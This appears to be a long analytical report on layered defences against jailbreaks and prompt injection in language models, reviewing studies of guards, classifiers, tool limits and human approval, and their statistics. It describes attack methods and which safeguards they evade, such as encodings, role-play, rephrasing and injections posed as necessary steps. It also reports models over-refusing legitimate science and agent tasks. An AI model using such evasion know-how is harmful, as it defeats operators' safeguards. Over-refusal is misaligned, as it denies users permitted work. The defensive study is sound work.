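An input guard can catch a Base64 request if something decodes it first. Role-play is harder to catch because honest users write the same kinds of stories. Guards built for jailbreaks also do poorly on prompt injection. *Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested five guard set-ups on 203 injections, and the guards missed between 51 and 91 percent of them. None of the injections took over the guards, which kept classifying text as intended. Input guards also have little to detect when a retrieved document contains a planted falsehood.

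### Marking untrusted text

The software next joins the user's request and the emails into one string. In 2024 Microsoft researchers introduced spotlighting, which marks the untrusted part of that string. The software might put a special character between all the words of an email, or encode the email in Base64. The system prompt tells the model to treat text in this form as material to work on, not as instructions. Marking the whole email helps because the model can easily lose track of a single marker at the start of a long one.

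According to *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026), another study found that spotlighting cut attack success on GPT models from above 50 percent to below 2 percent. In the paper's own test on two small Qwen2.5 models, a warning in the prompt reduced how often the smaller model followed injected commands from 67 to 65 percent, and the larger model from 86 to 55 percent. Spotlighting combined with a detector reduced the rates to 12 percent and 0, respectively. Both studies used static attacks, so the results don't show how well spotlighting works against an attacker who knows about it.

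Marking helps against indirect injection, including instructions planted in a document store, but not against planted falsehoods or against Base64 and role-play jailbreaks, where the user wrote all the text.

### Training the model

The developer has already trained the model to refuse harmful requests and to rank its sources of instructions. Refusal training covers jailbreaks, though Base64 and role-play exploit gaps in it. It gives the model no reason to refuse to forward sales figures, because that is an ordinary office task. Instruction-hierarchy training is meant for that case, and teaches the model to follow the higher-ranking source when instructions conflict.

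*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) improved on a similar method, Meta-SecAlign, which trains a model to ignore instructions in untrusted data. Meta-SecAlign takes an ordinary request with some data and inserts a second request into the data. It then trains the model to prefer an answer to the user's request over an answer to the inserted one. The software puts untrusted data under its own role tag so that the model can learn what the tag means.

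The training formula also penalizes the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, which normally keeps it useful. But the original model obeys injections, so on these examples the penalty preserves the very weakness that the training should remove. SecPO changes the behaviour that the model has to stay close to:

$$\pi_{\text{target}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{injected}}) = \pi_{\text{original}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}}),$$

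where $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$ gives the probability of each possible answer to input $x$. The model should answer an email containing an injection as the original model would have answered the same email without it. The researchers can calculate this target because they inserted the injection themselves and still have the clean version.

They also used adversarial training, training the model on attacks tailored to it. For each example, another language model rewrote the injection up to 240 times, and the researchers trained on the most effective version. They did this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then reused the attacks to train the larger Qwen3.6-27B.

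An automated attacker had up to 800 attempts at each of 80 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. At least one attempt succeeded on 81.3 percent of tasks with the undefended Qwen model, 78.8 percent with Meta-SecAlign and 8.8 percent with SecPO. The SecPO figure is 7 tasks out of 80, so with sampling error alone, the true rate could be roughly 4 to 17 percent. Training with SecPO didn't make the model less useful, as it completed 90.7 percent of tasks without attacks, compared with 89.7 percent before.

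In a separate test of instruction following, adversarial training with the old formula cut the attack's success rate against Meta-SecAlign from 93.7 percent to 60.9 percent, and switching to the new formula cut it further to 13.3 percent.

Many of the attacks that still worked presented an unauthorized action as a necessary step in the user's own task. In one case, a user asked the model to repair a programming environment, and a project file contained a claim that the tests needed some unrelated code to pass. The model made the repair and also wrote and ran that code. On another benchmark, the agent completed the user's task in 75 of the 140 successful attacks, so a user who checked only the result would have seen nothing wrong. A ranking of instructions can miss these injections, like others that add to the user's task without contradicting it.

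SecPO deals only with indirect injection, and only where the software can mark untrusted text for the model. Chen and colleagues also point out that an attacker may not need an instruction. A false bug report could lead an agent to install the attacker's software without being told to.

### Checking the answer

An output guard checks what the model writes. It suits Base64 and role-play jailbreaks because dangerous instructions are still dangerous when a character in a story gives them. The best-documented example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

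The "constitution" is a list of what the model may and may not write about. The model may give a recipe for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Claude used the list to generate many sample requests and answers. Anthropic translated some, rewrote others in the style of known jailbreaks, and trained two classifiers on the results. The output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in the paper of the same name, report that the input classifier can block attempts to get around the output classifier.

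Anthropic tested the classifiers on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the share that succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86 to 4.4 percent. The starting rate was high partly because the prompts included many of the most effective known attacks. The classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7 percent and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points, although the increase in refusals was within sampling error.

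People did better than the prepared prompts. In a week-long public challenge in February 2025, the 339 participants who passed at least one of the eight questions spent about 3,700 hours in total. Four passed all eight, one of them using a single strategy that worked across the questions (a universal jailbreak). Encodings and role-play were among the most successful approaches. The participants had an advantage over real attackers because an automatic grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough.

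Further testing revealed that some harmful answers looked innocent unless the classifier also had the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads both together. It used 50 percent more computing than the older pair, so they put a cheaper check in front of it. The cost per exchange is then

$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2,$$

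where $c_1$ is the cost of the cheap check, $c_2$ the cost of the full one, and $e$ the share of exchanges that the cheap check passes on. In their first version, the cheap check cost about a third as much as the full one and passed on about 10 percent of traffic. The total was $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$ of the cost of running the full check on everything.

The final version replaced the lightweight classifier with a probe, which adds almost no computation because it reads numbers the model has already calculated. The probe sent 5.5 percent of traffic to the full classifier, which brought total computation to about 0.055, an eighth of the previous level. For those exchanges, the software averages the scores from the probe and the full classifier. The average works better than either score alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

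The table compares the four systems. An attack is a serious breach if, on more than five of eight test questions, it got an answer that the researchers scored as at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Serious breaches per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
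| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two-stage system with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The savings in computing are clear, but the evidence for better protection is weaker. The four breach rates are based on 13, 2, 5 and 1 breaches. At the older pair's rate, the 198,000 attempts on the final system would have produced about 3.7 breaches. If breaches were independent, a system with that same rate would still have one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance.

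The size of the fall in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports an 87 percent drop, from the original 0.38 percent to 0.05 percent. But the older design refused only 0.073 percent of traffic in the later comparison, so most of the drop probably came from changes other than the new architecture.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours of testing, though experts outside the bounty programme had found some for the two-stage system without the probe. Getting past the classifiers can also make the model less useful to the attacker. On a test of graduate-level science questions, two attacks that disguised the question and answer lowered Claude Opus 4's score from 74 percent, one to 32 percent and the other to 49 percent.

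A guard protects only the traffic that passes through it. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. These classifiers also screen only for bioweapons content, so they would not stop the office assistant from forwarding the sales figures.

### The price of a guard

Wang, Ji and colleagues tested 13 guard set-ups on an open Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. With no guard, attacks succeeded 23.7 percent of the time on average. The best guard, which reasons about each request before classifying it, lowered this to 13.5 percent, but it was among the slowest and used the most memory. Most of the others added no more than about half a second. One method, which randomly changes characters in the prompt, raised average attack success to 30.3 percent because it made one kind of multi-message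 attack far more effective.

False positive rates depended heavily on the type of request. One guard wrongly flagged 22.1 percent of 1,000 harmless requests chosen because they sounded harmful, but no guard flagged more than 8.3 percent of 805 ordinary requests. WildGuard, an open guard model, wrongly flagged more than 10 percent of the harmful-sounding requests when it read only the request, and less than 5 percent when it also read the model's answer. However, guards always took longer when they read the answer too, because they had to wait for it.

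These are older guards and an older model, but lost usefulness is still a problem. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Claude Fable models and sends many of the flagged ones to a less capable model, and it acknowledges that some of those requests are harmless. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that in tests by the firm Vals AI, Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18 percent on the same graduate-level science test when flagged questions went to the other model, and 55.56 percent when refusals counted as failures. Counting refusals as failures lowered its overall score across all the firm's benchmarks only from 75.14 to 74.92 percent, so a company that looked at the average would miss a large loss of usefulness to scientists.

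Agents can lose usefulness in the same way. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.0 completed 70 percent of the tasks in a benchmark, compared with 83 percent for GPT-5.5, and that excessive refusals explained much of the gap.

### Limiting what the model can do

Suppose the stranger's email has tricked the model into generating a request to send the sales figures. Ordinary code can still block the request. The simplest rule is a list of permitted tools, but this assistant needs to send email for other tasks, so the list would let the message through. A stricter rule grants permissions for each task. Summarizing email requires permission to read email but not to send it, so the software would block the message whatever the model outputs.

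Aljumaily and colleagues compared four versions of such a check on 33 harmful tool requests. A list of permitted tools let 27 through. Simple checks on details such as the recipient's address let 18 through, and more careful ones let 6 through. Permissions tied to the task let 1 through. They then tested the strictest version with the two Qwen models, using 156 runs for each. The models attempted the attacker's action in 64 and 84 percent of runs, respectively, but the check allowed it in only 2 and 12 runs (1.3 and 7.7 percent).

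Tool limits work against all four routes when the attacker's goal is an unauthorized action. They don't stop a jailbroken chatbot from writing a dangerous answer, since that needs no tool, and they don't stop the model from putting a planted falsehood into a requested report. They also block some useful work. CaMeL plans its steps from the user's request alone, then checks each tool call against rules about where the data came from. It solved 77 percent of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system.

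A less rigid option is taint tracking, in which the software labels text from untrusted sources and applies stricter rules once the model has read it. The assistant could send files freely until it opened the stranger's email, after which it would need the user's approval. This addresses indirect injection and planted instructions if the labels are right, but not jailbreaks, where the text comes from the user.

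### Asking a person

Asking users to approve an agent's actions works if they read the prompts. Someone who asked for a summary should be surprised by a prompt to approve sending sales figures to a stranger. But Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved about 93 percent of permission prompts and paid less attention as they saw more of them. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the actions were presumably harmless.

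Repeated attempts can get a bad request past even a careful reviewer. If a reviewer catches 90 percent of bad requests and never tires, the chance of approving at least one of 20 bad requests is about 88 percent.

In a simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, a fully compromised model that kept asking always got a severe action approved when human review and taint tracking were the only safeguards. Automatically denying further requests after a fixed number helped. With strict tool limits in place, asking for approval after the model had read untrusted text lowered the average harm from 0.69 to 0.26 on a 10-point scale, but interrupted the user about 0.57 times per harmless task. The researchers assumed values for reviewers' attention and the reliability of taint tracking, so the simulation illustrates the trade-off but doesn't measure it.

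Developers can show users fewer permission prompts by running the agent in a sandbox, where its actions can do little harm. But someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) explains. Skipping all permission prompts is easy but usually unsafe. Auto mode is a compromise in which classifiers make many of the decisions the user previously made.

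### Monitoring accounts

Some misuse is visible only across many requests. A user might split a harmful project into innocent-looking parts, or try dozens of disguises until one works. A company can investigate accounts that repeatedly set off its classifiers, then suspend those accounts or update its safeguards.

Anthropic also has Claude assess its own conversations. After each response, the software adds a short instruction asking Claude to state whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should look at it. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* that Claude Fable 5 flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with a false positive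 rate of 1 percent. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't count misuse that both missed. A 1 percent false positive rate would produce 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations, so reviewers need the urgency score to decide which flags to check first.

Comparing conversations also reduces privacy, because someone has to keep them. Some business customers don't let Anthropic retain theirs. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that looks for misuse spread across many of these customers' requests while the data stays in their own cloud storage.

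Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists operations that its investigators disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including a network of fake dating apps and systems for surveilling dissidents. This kind of account monitoring suits jailbreaks, where the account holder is the attacker. In an indirect injection the account holder is the victim, so the account's history may not look suspicious. Monitoring also usually comes too late to prevent the first harmful answer.

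### Which layers cover which routes

The table assumes that each layer works as designed. Under RAG poisoning, it distinguishes planted instructions from planted falsehoods where the difference matters.

| Layer | Main effect | Prompt injection | Base64 | Role-play | RAG poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input screening | Fools the model less often | Some attacks | If decoded | Some attacks | Some instructions, few falsehoods |
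| Marking untrusted text | Fools the model less often | Mainly indirect | No | No | Instructions only |
| Refusal training | Fools the model less often | Only if the task is harmful | Partly | Partly | Only if the task is harmful |
| Instruction-hierarchy training | Fools the model less often | Yes, but weak against false "necessary steps" | No | Only false claims of rank | Instructions only |
| Output guard | Limits damage | Only if the output breaks its rules | If it can read the answer | Yes, within its subject | Only if the output breaks its rules |
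| Tool limits | Limits damage | Actions | Actions | Actions | Actions, not false answers |
| Human approval | Limits damage | Actions | If the reviewer is not the attacker | If the reviewer is not the attacker | Actions, not false answers |
| Taint tracking | Limits damage | Indirect | No | No | If the store counts as untrusted |
| Account monitoring | Limits later damage | Mainly direct | Over time | Over time | Rarely |

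These layers protect least against planted falsehoods because, apart from controls on the document store itself, none of them reliably checks whether a document is true.

### Google's layers for Gemini

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes how the company combined several of these layers to protect its assistant Gemini from indirect injection. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks and added safeguards around it. If a user asks Gemini to summarize email and one message contains a malicious instruction, classifiers are meant to detect that message and leave it out. The software also surrounds the content with reminders to do the user's task and ignore any instructions in it.

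Other safeguards are meant to limit the damage if an injection gets through. Gemini doesn't display images from outside addresses, because loading one can send private data to whoever controls the address. Google says this makes Gemini immune to the image-based leak in EchoLeak, a flaw found in Microsoft's Copilot. Gemini also removes suspicious links from answers and asks the user to confirm some risky actions, such as deleting calendar events. When a safeguard stops an attack, the user gets a notice with a link to an explanation.

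The confirmation step covers only certain actions, so users see fewer prompts, but its protection depends on which actions it covers. Google says it aims to make attacks harder, more expensive and easier to detect. It published no attack success rates or false positive rates with this description, so outsiders can't tell how much each layer contributes or how often it interferes with legitimate use.

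## How far have layered safeguards cut attack success in published tests?

Layered safeguards reportedly cut attack success from 75 to 14 percent, but no published study with those two numbers has been found. Readers therefore can't check which models and attacks the figure refers to, how many attempts it is based on, or what counted as a success. Several tests with known methods have found drops of about that size, so the figure is plausible, but it can't be used as evidence without a source.

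A fall from 75 to 14 percent is 61 percentage points. Relative to the starting rate, it is

$$\frac{75 - 14}{75} \approx 0.81,$$

a cut of 81 percent. Three attempts in four succeed without the safeguards, and about one in seven with them. A fall from 7.5 to 1.4 percent is also an 81 percent cut, though it is only about 6 points, so a relative cut is hard to interpret without the rate it started from.

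Sample size matters too. If the 14 percent came from 14 successes in 100 attempts, the 95 percent Wilson confidence interval runs from about 8.5 to 22 percent. With 140 successes in 1,000 attempts, it narrows to between 12 and 16 percent. Both intervals account only for random variation within the test. If real attackers use different methods from the testers, their success rate could be well outside either interval.

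### Three layers around a retrieval chatbot

The closest match with a known method comes from Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), who reported in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* that attack success fell from 71.4 to 11.3 percent. They built a customer-support chatbot that retrieved three chunks per question from a store of 500 documents. Its system prompt told it to keep its instructions secret, stay in its role and stick to customer support. They attacked it through both user messages and planted documents, and averaged the results across GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

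The first layer screens the user's message. It decodes any Base64, looks for known attack phrases, and runs a classifier trained on other attacks. The second layer labels each part of the prompt as coming from the operator, a document or the user, tells the model which of them has priority, and scans the retrieved chunks for commands. The third checks the answer for leaked instructions, harmful content and departures from the support role. Ahmed and colleagues tested every combination:

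| Layers switched on | Attack success | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 0% |
| Input screening | 44.2% | 5.1% |
| Source labels | 51.8% | 1.3% |
| Answer check | 38.6% | 6.7% |
| Input screening and source labels | 31.5% | 5.8% |
| Input screening and answer check | 26.7% | 6.9% |
| Source labels and answer check | 22.4% | 7.4% |
| All three | 11.3% | 4.8% |

The full system let through half as many attacks as the best pair of layers, so each layer seems to have contributed something. The combined effect was smaller than the sum of the individual effects, although the paper states the opposite. Alone, the three layers lowered attack success by 27.2, 19.6 and 32.8 percentage points, which add up to 79.6, but together they lowered it by 60.1. A drop of 79.6 points was impossible because attack success started at 71.4%.

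The study's headline sample of 5,080 includes harmless questions and all the training data. The final test had 284 attacks, of which 32 got through, and the true rate could be roughly 8 to 15 percent given sampling error alone. The described sources of attacks add up to 2,240, but the summary table lists 2,840. Many of the attacks were paraphrases, because GPT-4o wrote two new versions of each original. Unless the researchers kept all versions of an attack together in either the training set or the test set, the classifier trained on near copies of attacks in the test.

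The scoring also favoured the answer check, which was the third layer. An attack aimed at the system prompt counted as successful if the answer's embedding was at least 0.85 similar to that prompt, and the check blocked answers at the same threshold. For harmful content, Llama Guard 2 both filtered the answers and judged whether attacks had succeeded. On these two goals, the check had therefore already removed nearly everything that would have counted as a success. A leak that conveyed the instructions in very different words could have got past the check and not been counted. The third goal, getting the model to abandon its role, had a separate judge based on GPT-4o.

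The false positive rates are also odd. A harmless question counted as a false positive if any layer blocked or altered it. The first layer receives the same questions whether or not the others are on, so the full system should have at least as many false positives as the first layer alone. Ahmed and colleagues report fewer. They attribute this to the source labels, which keep injections away from the answer check, but harmless questions contain no injections. A rate of 4.8 percent is about 11 of the 224 questions, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 9 percent. The questions were also easy, drawn from web searches about customer support. Yang, Li and colleagues found that guard models raised far more false alarms on legitimate financial requests.

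Of the 32 attacks that succeeded, 12 used wording that the classifier didn't recognize. Another 8 used hints rather than commands in a retrieved document. Seven shifted the chatbot's persona too slightly to trigger the answer check. The researchers say the last 5 were spread over several messages, although they describe the whole test as using single messages.

### How much each added layer removes

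Ramakrishnan and Balaji (2025), in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, found an even larger fall in attack success with a similar design. They planted attacks in the documents that a model retrieves, then added three safeguards one at a time. The first was a filter that compares retrieved text with known attacks and with harmless passages. The second was a prompt that clearly marks where each document begins and ends and warns the model that the documents may contain malicious instructions. The third was a check on the answer, done partly by a smaller model trained to spot signs of an attack.

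| Safeguards | Attack success | Share of remaining attacks stopped | False positives | Task performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | | 0% | 100% |
| Filter | 41.0% | 44% | 8.2% | 97.1% |
| Filter and prompt | 23.4% | 43% | 6.4% | 95.8% |
| Filter, prompt and answer check | 8.7% | 63% | 5.7% | 94.3% |

The filter cut attack success by 32 percentage points and the answer check by only 15, but the answer check came last, when fewer attacks were left. It stopped a larger share of the attacks that reached it than any other layer did. The table covers only one order of layers, so it doesn't show how well the answer check would have done alone. Ahmed and colleagues did test the layers separately, and found that checking the answer was the most effective single safeguard, though the scoring helped it.

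The false positive rate fell as Ramakrishnan and Balaji added layers. They attribute this to the answer check, which can rescue harmless text that the filter wrongly flagged. That makes sense for the last step, but it doesn't explain the drop from 8.2 to 6.4 percent, because the middle layer only changes the wording of the prompt. Most false positives came from legitimate text that sounds like instructions, such as technical documentation, so an assistant for programmers would probably have more of them than this test suggests.

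The benchmark's 847 attacks are variations on only 200 templates, so they are less informative than 847 independent attacks would be. The seven models, which included GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B, date from 2023 or earlier. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded 61.4 percent of the time on Claude 2.1 and 82.3 percent on Mistral 7B. The attacks didn't change in response to the safeguards, and most of those that still worked with safeguards in place were in the most sophisticated of three groups.

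*PromptGuard a structured framework for injection resilient language models* describes four layers that lowered full attack success from 28.1 to 4.5 percent. This 84 percent cut is close to the 88 percent that Ramakrishnan and Balaji achieved, but it removed 24 percentage points instead of 64 because the starting rate was much lower. In a separate comparison of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 2, the same framework lowered injection success by only 40 to 70 percent.

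### Results of zero

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2025) reduced attack success to zero in *A Multi-Agent LLM Defense Pipeline Against Prompt Injection Attacks*. They tried two arrangements of language models, as well as a simple filter with a fixed list of patterns. In one arrangement, a coordinator model reads the user's message first and sends it to the main model only if it looks safe. In the other, a guard model checks the main model's answer. The main models were ChatGLM-6B and Llama 2 13B, both old and small.

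| Safeguard | Successes without it | Successes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern filter | 30 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Coordinator | 10 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Guard on the answer | 15 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

None of the 200 attempts succeeded with safeguards on. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate for attacks like these would probably be below 1.5 percent. But many of the attempts were repeats, because the collection contains only 55 different attacks. Counting each attack once raises that upper limit to about 5.5 percent.

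The pattern filter's perfect score is a bigger problem for the study. Hossain and colleagues took the filter's patterns from the same collection that supplied the attacks, so it already had patterns for the attacks it was tested on. Because this filter scored perfectly, the test can't show whether the two more elaborate systems are any better. Many of the attacks were also weak. Direct commands to override the system prompt never worked, even without safeguards. Hossain and colleagues say that harmless questions still worked normally, but they give no false positive rate.

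*Prompt Fencing* (2025) also reports a fall to zero, from 260 successes in 300 attempts. This method puts signed boundaries around the parts of a prompt, so that a gateway can detect tampering, and tells the model how to interpret them. The paper calls the result a proof of concept. The signatures guarantee only that nobody has altered the boundaries, not that the model will follow them. Zero successes in 300 attempts is also compatible with an attack success rate of up to about 1 percent on similar attacks.

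### Averages that hide the attacks that work

The tests described so far concern prompt injection. For jailbreaks, *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), presented at the ACL conference on computational linguistics, is the broadest comparison. The researchers collected 17 attacks and ran them on up to nine models, using 160 questions that providers' policies forbid. GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers. They also tested eight defences, separately and all together, against the 16 attacks that change the prompt. The defences included three versions of Llama Guard, a perplexity filter, a reminder in the prompt to behave responsibly, and Prompt-Guard, a small detector from Meta.

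Averaged over the 16 attacks, success fell from 51 percent with no defence to 7 percent with all eight. The best single defence, Prompt-Guard, brought it down to about 20 percent. But results for individual attacks varied widely:

| Type of attack | No defence | Best single defence | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular persona prompt | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Automated search starting from a known prompt | 87% | 0% | 0% |
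| Base64 | 16% | 3% | 2% |
| Translation into Zulu | 30% | 4% | 4% |
| Repeated rewriting by another model | 65% | 35% | 19% |
| Harmless-looking wording | 63% | 41% | 36% |

The attack that succeeded most often without defences stopped working once they were added, because it relied on a known prompt of a kind that Prompt-Guard recognized almost every time. The attacks that worked best against the defences produced varied, natural text, which has no fixed pattern for a detector to find. Few attacks were therefore close to the average success rate of 7 percent. Nine of the 16 succeeded at most 2 percent of the time, while the most resistant succeeded more than a third of the time.

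Stacking defences helped most when no single one worked well. Against the persona prompt and the Zulu attack, one defence alone did as well as all eight together. Repeated rewriting succeeded 35 percent of the time against the best single defence and 19 percent of the time against all eight.

The starting rates need careful interpretation because the models answered 42 percent of the questions when asked plainly, with no jailbreak. They answered only 3 percent of questions about illegal activities but 94 percent of those about failing to disclose the use of AI. Base64 succeeded less often than plain asking, at 16 percent, presumably because several models couldn't read it. On GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, the most capable models in the test, it succeeded 49 percent of the time. Chu and colleagues measured how many attacks got past the defences and succeeded, but did not include false positives among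 their metrics. That matters most for the full set of eight filters, since any one of them could block a harmless request.

A change in scoring can affect the reported success rate as much as a change in safeguards. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) scored the same 1,750 responses from seven models in three ways. The success rate was 29.1 percent when a judge model counted partly harmful answers as successes, 27.0 percent under a set of fixed rules, and 2.6 percent when only fully harmful answers counted. Switching from the first method to the third lowers the rate by 91 percent with no change in safeguards. The first two methods gave similar overall rates but differed on Llama-3.1-8B, where the judge's rate was 18.4 percent and the fixed rules' rate was 40.8 percent.

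### A public contest

Most of these tests used attacks written in advance, but attackers can change their approach after each failure, which can make a detector much less useful. The detector in *BrowseSafe++* (2026) blocked 94.5 percent of the original malicious pages, but an attacker with 64 tries succeeded on 84 percent of tasks.

In March 2025 the security company Pangea offered $10,000 in prizes for getting a chatbot to reveal secret phrases. Pangea's *Defending Against Prompt Injection* reports that players submitted nearly 330,000 prompts in a month. In the first of the game's three rooms, only the system prompt protected the phrases. The second added filters on the player's messages and the chatbot's answers, including one that removed the secret phrase if it appeared in plain text. The third added a prompt injection detector.

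| Room | Safeguards | Players who escaped | Average success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System prompt | 155 of 806 (19%) | 7% |
| 2 | System prompt and filters | 4 of 108 (4%) | 0.2% |
| 3 | System prompt, filters and injection detection | 1 of 86 (1%) | 0.003% |

Pangea concludes that each new kind of safeguard made attacks more than ten times harder. The company sells such safeguards, so it has an interest in that conclusion. It is believable that the safeguards helped, but the rooms differed in other ways too. In the last of Room 1's five levels, where the system prompt was still the only protection, the success rate was only 0.4 percent. In the first level of Room 2, which added filters, it was 0.6 percent. A well-written system prompt was apparently about as hard to beat as a system with filters at the easiest setting.

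The averages also give every level equal weight. Players made most of their Room 1 attempts on the hardest level, and counting all attempts equally lowers that room's success rate from 7 to 2.7 percent. Each attempt was a whole session with the chatbot and could contain several prompts. Players who had already won a level could keep trying to win it with a shorter prompt, so there were many more successes than successful players.

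The groups of players also differed. Room 2 had 108 players and 155 people had escaped Room 1, so those who went on were probably better than average, which would make Room 2's safeguards look weaker than they were. Room 3's 86 players can't all have got there by doing well in Room 2, because only four people had come close to clearing it. Those four beat its first four levels, which Pangea counts as an escape, but nobody beat the fifth. In that level the chatbot could answer only "yes" or "no", which kept the secret safe but made the chatbot nearly useless.

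Players made 32,069 attempts in Room 3, and one succeeded. It came from a professional security tester who spent two days on the room. A single success was enough to reveal the secret, so the low success rate per attempt overstates the protection.

### When one layer does most of the work

More layers don't guarantee a larger cut in attack success. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an output filter prevented every leak of a secret in 15,000 attacks. A stack of defences that relied on the model's own behaviour, without the output filter, let some leaks through in 5,000 attacks. But the stack's worst leak scored 0.10 for severity, compared with 0.9 or more for each of those defences alone. For an operator protecting a password, the output filter would be the obvious first choice, and the other layers would mainly limit the damage if the filter failed.

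The same study shows that a short test can understate a defence's leak rate. One defence, which repeats the operator's instructions after the user's text, had a leak rate of 0.4 percent in the first 25 rounds of attacks and 3.8 percent over 277 rounds.

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), fluently written jailbreaks succeeded 74 percent of the time without safeguards, almost the same as the untraceable 75 percent. A guard model lowered this to 3 percent, while five of the six other safeguards had no effect distinguishable from chance in the test. A product with all seven could truthfully advertise that its seven layers sharply reduced attack success, although the guard model would account for nearly all of the reduction.

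Sometimes no layer helps much. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested six defences that act on the user's input against jailbreaks that rely on meaning rather than odd characters. The best average improvement was 2.67 percent.

Fewer attacks also succeed against newer models without safeguards, so added layers have fewer left to block. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) found that indirect injections against undefended agents succeeded 17.0 percent of the time on average, ranging from 11.1 to 23.2 percent depending on the model. One layer of a defence called DRIFT removes text that tries to redirect the agent's task. With that layer alone, attack success fell to 6.6 percent, and agents completed 98.0 percent of tasks when there was no attack. Adding DRIFT's second layer, which holds the agent to a plan and a checklist, kept attack success about the same, at 7.0 percent, but lowered task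 completion to 88.9 percent.

CaMeL's strict tool limits produced the lowest attack success rate in that study, 1.3 percent. Under those limits, agents completed 13.3 percent of tasks, compared with 77 percent for CaMeL on AgentDojo. Strict control evidently lowers task completion much more for some kinds of task than for others.

However, a good guard can stop most attacks with little loss of useful work. In *CT0* (2026), a study of a model for cybersecurity work, an unguarded agent completed 23 of 32 harmless tasks and fell for 16 of 64 attacks. One guard cut the successful attacks to 4 but also cut the completed tasks to 13. Another cut the successful attacks to 2 and left 22 tasks completed. Attack success alone would not show that the first guard made the agent fail at nearly half the work it could do before.

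### The main tests side by side

The percentages in this table measure different things, from an answer that a judge model considers unsafe to a player learning a secret phrase.

| Test | Without layers | With layers | Sample | Models | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untraced figure | 75% | 14% | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Ahmed and colleagues | 71.4% | 11.3% | 284 attacks, 224 harmless questions | GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B | 4.8% |
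| Ramakrishnan and Balaji | 73.2% | 8.7% | 847 attacks from 200 templates, 500 harmless texts | Seven, from 2023 or earlier | 5.7% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20–30% | 0% | 55 attacks, 200 attempts with safeguards | ChatGLM-6B, Llama 2 13B | None reported |
| Chu and colleagues | 51% on average | 7% on average, 0–36% by attack | 16 attacks, 160 questions | Up to nine, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 | Not among its metrics |
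| Pangea | 19% of players (system prompt only) | 1% of players | 806 players in Room 1, 86 in Room 3 | One game chatbot | None reported |

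## Do several layers multiply their protection?

Safety engineers often picture layers of protection as slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but an accident happens only when the holes line up. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) applies this model to AI safeguards. If the layers fail independently, a second layer that misses a third of all attacks will also miss a third of those that got past the first, so the failure rates multiply. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) argues that layering should work because the mistakes of different guardrails "are likely to be uncorrelated".

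### Two layers facing the same attack

Suppose one layer misses 40 percent of attacks and another misses 35 percent. If their failures are independent, 0.40 × 0.35 = 14 percent of attacks get past both. In general, when both layers see the same input, the share that gets past both is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\, s_1 s_2$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares that each layer misses. The standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ measure how much each layer's results vary from attack to attack, and a layer that misses a share $p$ has $s = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The last symbol, $\rho$, is the correlation between the two layers' misses. It is 0 if the failures are independent and positive if the layers tend to miss the same attacks. With a correlation of 0.5, the example becomes

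$$0.14 + 0.5 \times \sqrt{0.40 \times 0.60} \times \sqrt{0.35 \times 0.65} \approx 0.26.$$

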